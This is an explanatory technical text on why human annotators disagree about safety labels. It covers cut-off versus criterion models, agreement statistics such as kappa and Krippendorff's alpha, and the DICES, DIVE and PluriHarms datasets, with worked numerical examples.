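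The model does less well at accounting for how often people contradict themselves. For items of middling typicality, it implies that people depart from their own usual answer 26% of the time on average. Verheyen and colleagues compare this with the 22% of answers that McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed between sessions, but the two figures measure different things. Someone who departs from their usual answer 26% of the time would give different answers in two independent sessions about 38% of the time. Even if some people waver much more than others, an average of 26% implies that at least 26% of answers change, which is still more than the students' 22%. The students may have changed fewer answers partly because they remembered the first session. Some may also have had a stable ranking of their own, which a model with one shared ranking has to treat as chance.

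### Groups with different rankings

Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, reanalysed the same students' answers with a model that allows for hidden groups:

P(person c says item i belongs) = σ(α_g(β_gi − θ_c))

The subscript g stands for the group that person c belongs to. The parameter β_gi is the position of item i in that group's ranking, and α_g is the group's steepness. Each person still has their own cut-off θ_c, so members of one group share a ranking but can draw the line in different places. The procedure infers the groups from the answers by finding students whose answers fit a common ranking.

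More groups always allow a closer fit, so Verheyen and Storms tried one to five groups for each category and chose the number using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Each added group brings 24 new item positions, so a few unusual students aren't enough to justify one. One group was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture. Students split into two groups for fish (79% and 21%), insects (72% and 28%), tools (54% and 46%) and sports (51% and 49%), and into three for sciences (46%, 31% and 23%).

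The two sports groups ranked hiking and darts in opposite orders. The percentages below follow from the formula if α is 1 and everyone has a cut-off of 0. They illustrate the effect and are not the shares of yes answers in the study.

| | Position of hiking | Position of darts | Chance of "yes" to hiking | Chance of "yes" to darts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (51% of students) | −1.25 | 0.38 | 22% | 59% |
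| Group 2 (49% of students) | 0.45 | −0.95 | 61% | 28% |
| Both groups pooled | | | 41% | 44% |

Each group clearly ranks hiking and darts, but the two rankings cancel out in the pooled figures, which makes the activities look about equally borderline and people in general look unsure about both. Soft labels of 0.41 and 0.44 would hide this just as majority labels would. With the real data, the one-group model similarly predicted shares of yes answers between those of the two groups for hiking, darts, chess and billiards, while the two-group model came close to both groups' shares.

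When the groups differ in size, pooling their answers hides the smaller group's view. For the category "fish", oysters had a position of −2.45 in the larger group and 1.14 in the smaller. Under the same simplified assumptions, 8% of the larger group and 76% of the smaller would call an oyster a fish. The pooled share is 22%, which looks like a fairly safe "no".

To find out what each group weighed, Verheyen and Storms used lists of features that students considered important for each category, and had five students record which features applied to which items. They then checked which bundles of features predicted each group's ranking. Physical effort mattered to both sports groups. In the first group only, activities also ranked higher if they had rules, took place indoors or were done individually. Verheyen and Storms use this to explain why that group ranked darts above hiking.

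The results for fish are harder to interpret. Taken literally, they mean that people in the smaller group were less likely to call an item a fish if it had a tail and eyes. These people may have been thinking of seafood, which would explain why they accepted oysters and clams. The mixture model can detect that a group ranks items differently, but researchers still have to work out why, and with 24 items several explanations may fit.

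The groups' rankings were also similar, correlating .91 for sports and .73 for fish, so most of the difference came from a limited number of items. Two annotators could likewise agree on nearly every clear case of harm and still apply different criteria to contested cases.

### Comparisons cancel the cut-off

The Rasch formula has a consequence for preference labels that neither paper draws. Suppose an annotator labels two answers, i and j, and calls exactly one of them unsafe. If the two labels are independent, as the model assumes, the odds that the unsafe one is i are

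e^(α(β_i − θ)) / e^(α(β_j − θ)) = e^(α(β_i − β_j))

The cut-off θ has cancelled out. If people use the same scale to answer "Which of these two is more harmful?", they should pick i with probability σ(α(β_i − β_j)), however strict or lenient they are. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models. The result also fits the lock example, where the annotators disagreed about the label but agreed on which answer could do more harm.

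A difference in criteria doesn't cancel, because the positions depend on the group. With α at 1, members of the first sports group would pick hiking over darts as the better example of a sport 16% of the time, and members of the second would pick it 80% of the time. Hiking would get 48% of the pooled votes. A reward model fitted to those votes would give the two activities almost equal scores, as if nobody had much of a preference.

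A developer could therefore ask the same annotators both questions. If they split on the labels but agree on the comparison, they probably differ in their cut-offs. If they split on the comparison as well, they may have different criteria or may be wavering, and repeating the comparison would help show which. The comparison has to use the same word as the label, because "Which is better?" brings in helpfulness, tone and other qualities. These predictions come from the formula, and Verheyen and Storms's data can't confirm them because the study asked only yes-or-no questions.

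Differences in cut-off and differences in criterion also need different remedies. More exact wording may bring cut-offs closer together. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* (2026) cites experiments in which people's cut-offs varied more for "most" than for "more than half". But people who agree on a criterion may still use different cut-offs. Verheyen and Storms give the example of people who agree that baldness depends on the number of hairs but disagree about how many are too few.

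### How many concepts lie behind one word

If comparisons remove the effect of cut-offs, any disagreement that remains must come from something else. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a good deal of such disagreement. The researchers recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each one a single target, either an American politician or an animal such as a finch. Each person saw all 36 pairs of the nine other politicians or animals and chose the one in each pair that was more similar to the target. For a finch, one question was whether a whale or a penguin was more similar. Since everyone had to choose one of the two, a strict or lenient standard of similarity could not cause disagreement.

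Each pair appeared twice, and people repeated their own answer 88% of the time. Comparing this directly with the 50% average that Marti and colleagues report for different people would be misleading, because the 50% can't be a simple rate of agreement. On a question with two options, two random people agree at least about half the time however the votes split, but some of the reported values are as low as 33%. Marti and colleagues nevertheless take the 50% to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree.

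The main analysis groups people whose 36 answers are similar, while favouring a few large groups over many small ones. For example, if six of the first nine people are in one group, the tenth has a 6-in-10 chance of joining it and a 1-in-10 chance of starting a new one, before the method takes the tenth person's answers into account. The method allows about as much variation within a group as people showed between their own two answers, so ordinary self-inconsistency should not produce extra groups.

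With samples of up to 100 people per target, this gave 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. Marti and colleagues then borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If many groups in a sample have only one member, the wider population probably contains groups that the sample missed. They concluded that at least ten to thirty versions of a concept exist even for common nouns.

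Celeste Kidd, the paper's senior author, says in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* that two random people have around a 12% chance of sharing a concept of "penguin". That is roughly the chance if people were split evenly into eight groups, each with its own concept. It is slightly below the paper's range for animals, which is about 14% to 70%. But people in different groups still mean the same bird by "penguin", and may differ only over whether it is more like a whale or an eagle.

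People were also poor at predicting disagreement. For every question, they estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. They typically guessed about two thirds, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their guesses rose only when nearly everyone agreed. If annotators make the same mistake, a developer can't rely on them to flag contested items, because an annotator in a small minority will often expect most colleagues to agree with them.

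In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. The number of groups was similar, but this evidence is weaker because yes-or-no answers again depend on each person's cut-off. Two people who think of seals in the same way may disagree about whether a seal is graceful because they have different standards for "graceful". Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may have understood the features differently.

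An earlier study, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019), included words much closer to safety labels. It asked 104 people to classify deliberately difficult cases, such as whether preventing you from drinking soda is "safety" or "danger", and whether making true but misleading statements is "honesty" or "dishonesty". It found about five concepts per word, and people again overestimated how many others would agree with them.

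The design can't show that the five concepts of "safety" involve different criteria. Each word had ten cases, and even if everyone ranked those cases identically, differences in cut-off alone could produce eleven patterns, from no "safety" answers to ten. A method that sorts people by their patterns could then split people who share one ranking into several groups. Martí and colleagues would have needed comparisons, or a model with individual cut-offs, to rule this out.

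The same difference in method helps explain why Verheyen and Storms found one to three groups per category while Marti and colleagues found five or more. In the mixture model, people with different cut-offs can belong to the same group. The clustering method has no cut-offs, and members of a group can differ only by chance. The tasks also differed. Asking how many concepts of "harmful" exist therefore makes little sense without specifying how to count them.

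### Data requirements and pitfalls

Both of Verheyen's models need many answers from each person, and a record of who gave which answer. Verheyen and Storms had 250 people judge the same 24 items for each category, which gave about 6,000 answers per category. Models of individual annotators' safety rules need similar records. A dataset that stores only vote shares can't supply them, and neither can one in which each annotator sees a different handful of items.

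Sorting people reliably by their criteria also takes a good number of borderline items on which the groups disagree. Everyone calls tennis a sport, so that answer gives no clue to a person's criteria. In the simplified sports example, saying yes to hiking and no to darts is about five times as probable in group 2 as in group 1. Saying yes to both is only about 1.3 times as probable in group 2, and mostly suggests a low cut-off.

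Finding a single group doesn't prove that everyone shares the same criteria. The smallest group that Verheyen and Storms found had about 52 members, and their method could easily have absorbed a much smaller one into the majority. In *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019) gave the same eight categories to 1,868 Flemish adults and compared people under 62 with older people. Even after allowing for different cut-offs, they found that the two age groups treated an average of about three items per category differently, against 0.02 in simulations that assigned people to groups at random. Among men, the age groups differed in this way on five of the 24 fruit items, although the students' answers about fruit had needed only one group. The two age groups' overall rankings still correlated above .99, so a high correlation can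 hide real disagreement about particular items.

Verheyen and Storms acknowledge that their method may also impose separate groups on a continuum. Some people may care only about effort and others only about rules, with everyone else giving some weight to both. Their model also assumes that a person applies the same criteria to every item in a category. An annotator who judges questions about weapons by intent and medical advice by accuracy would violate that assumption.

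A person's group is not a fixed trait either. Verheyen and colleagues fitted the mixture model to the answers of the 60 students who responded twice, a month apart. Of the 59 who changed at least one answer about sports, 14 landed in a different group the second time. Those who switched tended to fit one group clearly in the first session and the other clearly in the second. The researchers had chosen categories with known criteria differences, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. They also had to add the new answers to the older data to get reliable estimates, so finding the same two groups again was not an independent replication. Still, if a developer sorts annotators into types only once, the types may reflect how each annotator happened to read the word that day.

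Different beliefs about the facts can look like different criteria. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms describe two people who both think a profession must require effort but disagree about how much effort testing video games takes. Testing video games therefore has a different position for each of them, and the model records a difference in criteria. Two annotators could similarly disagree about answer A if one believed that its description of lock-picking was already easy to find and the other did not. Giving both of them the facts might resolve the disagreement, but a new definition of "unsafe" would not.

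Only the distances between positions and cut-offs matter, so, like a reward model's scores, they have no fixed zero point. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms therefore set the younger adults' average cut-off to 0. They found that older adults had lower cut-offs for fish and vegetables, but the answers would fit equally well if older adults had the same cut-offs and saw every item as a slightly better example of its category. Similarly, if one group of annotators is more likely than another to call any given text unsafe, it may be stricter, or it may see more danger in every text. Telling these apart requires information from outside the votes, such as anchor labels on items whose status everyone accepts.

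## What agreement statistics measure and assume

Most annotation teams calculate an agreement coefficient rather than model each person's cut-offs and criteria. The coefficient is a single number for how consistently different people label the same items, and teams treat a high value as a sign of good data. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) found this practice in a review of 132 publications and in interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Some of the ten aimed for high agreement mainly because reviewers expected it.

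### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators agree. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and the amount depends on how common each label is. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

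Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A_o is the share of texts on which the annotators agreed. A_e is the share we would expect if each annotator kept their own overall rate of "unsafe" labels but assigned them without regard to the text. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

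Different cut-offs alone can produce a low kappa. Suppose two annotators rank 100 answers identically by harmfulness, but one labels the 30 most harmful answers unsafe and the other labels only the worst 10 unsafe. They agree on 80 answers. The agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, so kappa is 0.41.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators by counting the pairs who gave the same label. Five annotators form ten pairs. In answer A's 3–2 vote, four of those pairs match, so agreement is 0.4, while a 4–1 vote gives 0.6. Fleiss' kappa calculates expected agreement from everyone's pooled labels, not from each annotator's own rates. It uses only the vote counts, so it can't show who disagreed with whom.

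### Disagreement by degrees

Both kappas count every disagreement equally. If two annotators rate a text 4 and 5 on a seven-point severity scale, that costs as much as ratings of 1 and 7. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the gap into account:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared distance between labels that different people gave to the same item. D_e is the same average for labels drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't, and alpha then nearly equals Fleiss' kappa.

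For ordered levels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, bases the distance on how many labels fall between the two levels:

distance(c, k) = n_c/2 + (number of labels at levels between c and k) + n_k/2

Here n_c is the number of times annotators used level c. In Krippendorff's worked example, they used level 1 nine times, level 2 thirteen times and level 3 ten times. The distance from 1 to 2 is 11 and the distance from 1 to 3 is 22.5. Squaring these distances makes a disagreement between 1 and 3 count about four times as much as one between 1 and 2. The same labels give an alpha of 0.743 when the levels are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers. A reported alpha therefore means little unless we know which distance the researchers used.

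The ordinal form suits graded concepts better than the unordered one, but with safety labels it can give little weight to disagreement about how to rank the worst texts. Suppose annotators use level 1 of a severity scale 800 times, level 2 a hundred times, and levels 6 and 7 five times each. The distance between levels 1 and 2 is then 450, and the distance between levels 6 and 7 is 5.

The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in numerical ratings comes from differences between items rather than between annotators. Artstein and Poesio derive alpha from a similar comparison of variances. With the intraclass correlation, researchers can choose whether to count a constant gap between annotators as disagreement. If one annotator rates five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another rates them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the "consistency" version is 1 and the "absolute agreement" version is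 0.83. A large difference between the two versions suggests that some annotators are stricter than others.

Another version gives the reliability of an average. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.4, the average of five annotators' ratings has a reliability of 0.77. The same formula explains why Rosch's typicality averages could be so stable.

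### Why rare harms look unreliable

In each case in the table below, two annotators label 100 texts and agree on 92. The cases differ only in how many of those 92 texts they call unsafe and how many they call safe.

| | Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Only the first says unsafe | Only the second says unsafe | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is rare | 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 88.7% | 0.29 |
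| Harm is common | 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.84 |

When harm is rare, each annotator calls 94 of 100 texts safe, so they would agree on almost 89 texts by chance. Their actual agreement is about 3 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 11. Alpha gives the same two values to two decimal places.

Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. Here each annotator called six texts unsafe and they agreed on two of them, so kappa is close to a third. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value because annotators who call nearly everything safe will agree often, whether or not they can tell safe from unsafe. Others regard the low value as a flaw. Feinstein and Cicchetti named it the "kappa paradox" in 1990, according to *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies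 in Ophthalmology*.

A developer who needs examples of unsafe text has reason to worry about the low kappa, because a second annotator would reject most of the first one's unsafe labels. But the low kappa doesn't show that these annotators are less careful than the pair in the second row, and it depends heavily on which texts the developer selected. If the developer added 44 blatantly dangerous texts that both annotators called unsafe, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.88, although the annotators would still disagree about the same eight texts.

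Kappa is also unstable when harm is rare. If one annotator changed a single disputed label from "safe" to "unsafe", kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42 in the first row but only from 0.84 to 0.86 in the second. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in real samples of 100 texts.

Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which calculates expected agreement differently. With two labels it uses 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "unsafe" labels. AC1 is 0.91 when harm is rare and 0.84 when it is common, which reverses the order of the two rows. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model, so the two statistics estimate different quantities. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside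 alpha and kappa, which helps readers see when a low coefficient comes from a rare label.

### Where the thresholds came from

Researchers often call a coefficient above 0.8 good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 tolerable. Both numbers come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, a method in which social scientists code texts to draw conclusions from them. Reidsma and Carletta report in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) that Krippendorff chose 0.8 because correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was lower. Jean Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in 1996. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff had offered 0.67 only very cautiously, and that he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

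Medical researchers tend to use a more lenient scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.8 is "substantial". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells developers that values above 0.6 are generally acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. None of these thresholds came from measuring how well models learn from the labels.

Reidsma and Carletta did test that, in a simulation where they knew the correct labels. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels, introduced annotator errors, trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the annotators' labels, even at low kappas, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned the habit,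 and testing it on labels with the same habit overstated its accuracy. This inflation appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the input feature was a very strong guide to the correct label, but could appear even above 0.8 when the feature was a weak guide.

An annotator with a strict cut-off uses one label more often than colleagues do. Two safety datasets with the same kappa could therefore have quite different effects on a classifier, depending on whether the disagreement is random or comes from a few strict annotators.

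### One hidden answer for each item

Some methods try to recover a correct label from conflicting votes. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979, and Harvey and colleagues list it among the ways to identify "low-quality" annotators. It assumes that every item has one true class, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has fixed error rates. Given the true class, annotators make their errors independently. For safety labels, the procedure has four steps:

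1. Start by setting the probability that each item is truly unsafe to its share of "unsafe" votes.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate how common unsafe items are, and fill in an error table for each annotator. The table gives the chance that they answer "unsafe" when an item is truly unsafe and when it is truly safe.
3. Recalculate each item's probability of being unsafe. Multiply the overall share of unsafe items by the chance that each annotator would have given their actual answer if the item were unsafe. Do the same for "safe", then scale the two results so that they add up to 1.
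4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This works well if the hidden class is something like a disease that a later test could confirm, but it gives odd results for a graded concept. Suppose five annotators rank 100 answers identically. All five call 60 answers safe and 20 unsafe. The remaining 20 are borderline, and only the two stricter annotators call them unsafe.

Each borderline answer starts with a 0.4 probability of being unsafe, which falls to 0.25, 0.06 and 0.001 over the next three rounds. The method classifies all 20 as safe and gives the two strict annotators a false alarm rate of 25% (20 of the 80 "truly safe" answers). It finds no errors by the other three. A change in one person's cut-off would have changed which annotators looked incompetent. If one of the three lenient annotators had used the stricter cut-off, each borderline answer would have had a 3–2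 vote for "unsafe", like answer A. The method would then have classified all 20 as unsafe, and the two remaining lenient annotators would have appeared to miss half of all unsafe answers.

A developer can check for this problem, because shared cut-offs break the assumption of independent errors. If the two strict annotators each raised false alarms on a random 25% of the 80 safe answers, their false alarms would overlap on about 5 answers. In the example, they overlap on 20.

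### A continuous scale with a severity for each annotator

The Measuring Hate Speech project avoided a hidden yes or no altogether. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, placed 50,070 social media comments on a continuous scale that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. They recruited 11,143 American crowd workers, who answered ten graded questions about each comment. The model extends the Rasch formula to several questions and graded answers:

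log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that annotator j gives comment n the label k, and not the one just below it, on question i. θ_n is the comment's position on the scale, δ_i is the difficulty of the question and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching label k. The annotator's "severity", α_j, works like a cut-off. Each additional point divides the odds of the higher label by about 2.7. (The term makes more sense for exam markers, who give lower marks when they are severe.)

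Each worker labelled 26 comments, six of them from a common reference set. Kennedy and colleagues distributed the rest so that overlapping assignments connected the workers, which let the model compare workers who had mostly seen different comments. They reported a reliability of 94% for both the comments' scores and the workers' severities.

On this approach, annotators with different severities should give different labels to the same comment. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that identical labels are not essential, as long as each person interprets the questions consistently. In the Dawid-Skene example, such a model would put the 20 borderline answers in the middle of the scale and give the annotators two different cut-offs, without classifying anyone's answers as errors.

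The 94% measures how precisely the model separates comments after combining many answers, so it is not a kappa. The team also oversampled comments that looked very hateful or supportive, which made the comments in the sample easier to separate. The model uses one ranking of comments for all workers. The team removed workers who seemed to give poor labels, partly based on how well their answers fit the model, so someone who ranked comments by a different but coherent criterion could also have been removed.

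### The critique of a single truth

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the idea that every item has one correct label. They asked crowd workers and medical experts how pairs of terms in medical sentences were related. When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Workers disagreed when a sentence described the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce, because it only implies that antibiotics treat typhus. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is useful information about which sentences are unclear.

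They also criticise the usual response to disagreement, which is to write longer instructions. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the capital had to count as placing her in the capital. They argue that such rules raise agreement by forcing people to give labels they may not believe. In a related criticism, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) say that annotation research from 2020 to 2025 treats human disagreement as technical noise.

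The examples show that some sentences support more than one reading, but they don't establish Aroyo and Welty's larger claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Aroyo and Welty compare the accuracy of workers and experts, and they count it as a mistake when an expert marks a relation they know to be true but the sentence doesn't express. Both steps assume that some answers are better than others. Their method also labels as low quality any worker who consistently disagrees with the crowd and generally agrees with no other worker. This catches people who click at random, but it could also catch the only person in the sample with a particular point of view.

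Researchers who approach annotation as measurement accept that annotators can have good reasons to disagree, but they point out that disagreement has other causes too. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble:

| Source | What has gone wrong | Remedies they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator didn't follow the instructions | Retrain, give feedback or filter annotators |
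| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the case | Improve the instructions or categories |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | Reprocess or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on personal values or beliefs | Improve the instructions or categories |
| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as an AI model when the task called for human preferences | Filter annotators |

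Mistaking the cause of disagreement can hurt workers as well as data. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the task was probably unclear. High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels, since annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way or share the same prejudice.

The two camps differ most over subjectivity. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions, while Aroyo and Welty would expect those instructions to hide real differences. Which advice is right depends on what the labels are for. A developer who wants to apply a written safety policy needs annotators to follow it rather than their own values. But if the developer wants to know what people consider harmful, detailed instructions remove the differences that the labels should record.

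### Reading a low coefficient

A low coefficient means that labels depend heavily on who gives them, which matters most when each item has only one annotator. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches with the same guidelines, mainly because different people labelled them. Preference labels avoid the problem of rare categories. If the first and second response each win about half the time, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, and the 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues reported would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45.

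Two pairs of annotators can have similar kappas but disagree for different reasons. The two annotators who ranked 100 answers identically but called 30 and 10 of them unsafe had a kappa of 0.41. Suppose another pair each call 20 of the 100 answers unsafe but have only 10 of those in common. Like the first pair, they agree on 80 answers in total, and their kappa is 0.38. The first pair differ only in their cut-offs, while the second pair may have different criteria, or one or both may be careless.

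The full table of votes shows the direction of each disagreement, a clue that the coefficient leaves out. In the first pair, the stricter annotator called every disputed answer unsafe, while in the second, each annotator called half of the disputed answers unsafe. Harvey and colleagues recommend repeating items, which would help show whether the second pair are careless. They also recommend adding an option for items that nobody could label from the information provided.

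## Disagreement in safety-label datasets

Most annotation projects collect three to five labels per item, too few to tell a careless annotator from one with a minority view. Three newer datasets have far more labels per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents people's judgments of chatbot conversations. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset of ratings of AI-generated images. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) covers requests to a chatbot, which people rated for how harmful they were.

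| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Ratings per item | Form of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 in the US (104 after quality checks) | 104 | Yes, no or unsure on 16 questions |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 in the US and India (160 after quality checks) | 60–70 | Yes, no or unsure on 24 questions |
| DIVE | 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an image | 637 | About 32 | Five-point scale of harm |
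| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 100 in the US | 100 | 0 to 100 |

(Rastogi and colleagues report both 31,980 responses and 35,164 evaluations. The larger figure probably includes people who failed attention checks.)

None of these datasets is a random sample of what people ask AI systems. In the DICES conversations, people were trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. Rastogi and colleagues started from over 6,000 pairs that already had six safety labels each, and prioritized those with a 3–3 split. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and took 64% of their final prompts from the middle three levels. The datasets are therefore good for studying borderline cases, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often annotators would disagree about ordinary material.

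### How the questions shape the votes

In DICES-350, a single "yes" to any of the 16 questions makes the annotator's overall label "unsafe". The questions cover harmful content, bias, misinformation, political views and policy violations, so two annotators can give the same "unsafe" label for different reasons. The rule also magnifies small errors. If an annotator mistakenly answered "yes" 2% of the time, independently on each question, they would label 28% of safe conversations "unsafe".

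In-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. This imbalance suggests that the experts had a lower cut-off for "unsafe". A lower cut-off can't explain the 4%, though, and these experts also write the annotation guidelines, so they may have applied rules that the crowd didn't know or didn't accept.

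People rated each PluriHarms prompt on a scale from 0, anchored by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, anchored by a request for help with child trafficking. Their ratings varied most for prompts from the middle and upper-middle of the intended range. One heavily disputed prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. This resembles McCloskey and Glucksberg's finding that students disagreed most about items of intermediate typicality. But some of the pattern comes from the scale, because ratings that average 5 out of 100 have little room to spread. Differences in cut-off, differences in criteria and simple wavering would all produce the most disagreement in the middle, so the pattern isn't evidence for one over the others.

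The DIVE annotators rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They chose "not at all harmful" considerably more often when answering for themselves. Annotators who see an image the same way could therefore rate it differently if the instructions don't specify whose reaction to rate.

### How much background explains

Rastogi and colleagues recruited equal numbers of people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. With image topic and other background held constant, a randomly chosen rating from a woman was higher than one from a man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest ethnic difference was between Black and White annotators, with a probability of 0.57. The probability for the youngest group (18–27) compared with the oldest (44 and over) was 0.503, a difference that is statistically detectable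 but negligible in practice. When annotators estimated how others would react, the probability fell to 0.52 for gender and to 0.53 for Black and White annotators.

Annotators' demographic and psychological traits also explained little of the variation in PluriHarms ratings, accounting for 2.3%, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm or crime, accounted for 27.3%. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues argue that 2.3% still reflects a systematic signal, because most of the variation comes from the prompts, leaving little for traits to explain.

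A trait that raises all of a person's ratings works like a difference in cut-off, while one that changes how strongly the person reacts to a particular feature works like a difference in criteria. Li and colleagues found both kinds of effect. For example, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation each changed how much weight people gave to child harm, but these effects were small (coefficients of about 0.03).

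Individuals' ratings differed much more than their traits would predict. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 25.4 points when its examples were the group's average ratings. So people have stable habits that a model can learn from their past answers. The comparison doesn't separate how strict someone is in general from what they react to, because the 100 ratings reflect both.

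Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, examined whether culture explains more. They searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the demographics and the geographic background of annotators. They then assigned each person to a cultural zone based on the World Values Survey and fitted this model:

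rating = overall average + annotator effect + item effect + residual

The annotator effect is a single number that raises or lowers all of a person's ratings. Saakyan and colleagues found that adding each person's cultural zone to the model reduced the variance of these numbers by about 5% on average, roughly as much as adding demographics did. Adding cultural zone to a model that already included demographics reduced the variance by a further 4.6% on average and significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, though not in DIVE.

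The average depends heavily on one dataset, CulturalFrames, where the further reduction was 18.5%. Without that dataset, the average is 2.7%. In CulturalFrames, each culture's annotators judged their own set of images, so it is hard to tell whether the annotators were stricter or the images were more offensive. Even with CulturalFrames included, culture and demographics together leave around 90% of the variation in general strictness unexplained. Because the model gives each person one number for all items, it describes differences in cut-off but can't detect when two cultures object to different things.

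In the same study, Saakyan and colleagues also analyzed individual items. They sorted countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they stress survival or self-expression. In most datasets, about 10% of items were probably unsafe to most people in one group but safe to most people in every other group with enough ratings. With a stricter standard of proof, the share was about 3%.

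Some of these items seem to show clear differences in criteria. All five annotators from the traditional, self-expression group objected to a comment calling the Roman Catholic Church disgusting, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expression group did. But a group that was merely stricter would also be alone in objecting to some items. In DICES-990, which had annotators from only two of the groups, one group was alone in objecting to 107 of the 130 items and the other to the remaining 23. A difference in strictness could explain the 107 but not the 23, which may reflect different criteria or just chance, since the method accepts as few as three ratings from a group.

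### Whether groups use a graded scale alike

A rating of 4 out of 5 from one group might mean the same as a 3 from another. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested for such differences in DIVE and in 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. They compared each group's ratings with reference labels that marked each item as safe or unsafe. These labels came either from trained annotators who had followed written guidelines or from the ratings of everyone outside the group.

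Their first measure, which they call discrimination, is the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score from the group than a random safe item. The second measure, ordering, checks whether each step up the scale signals more danger. Let p(s) be the share of items with score s that the reference calls unsafe. For each score, the method calculates

Y(s) = Σ [p(s) − max(p(0), …, p(i))], summed over i from 0 to s − 1

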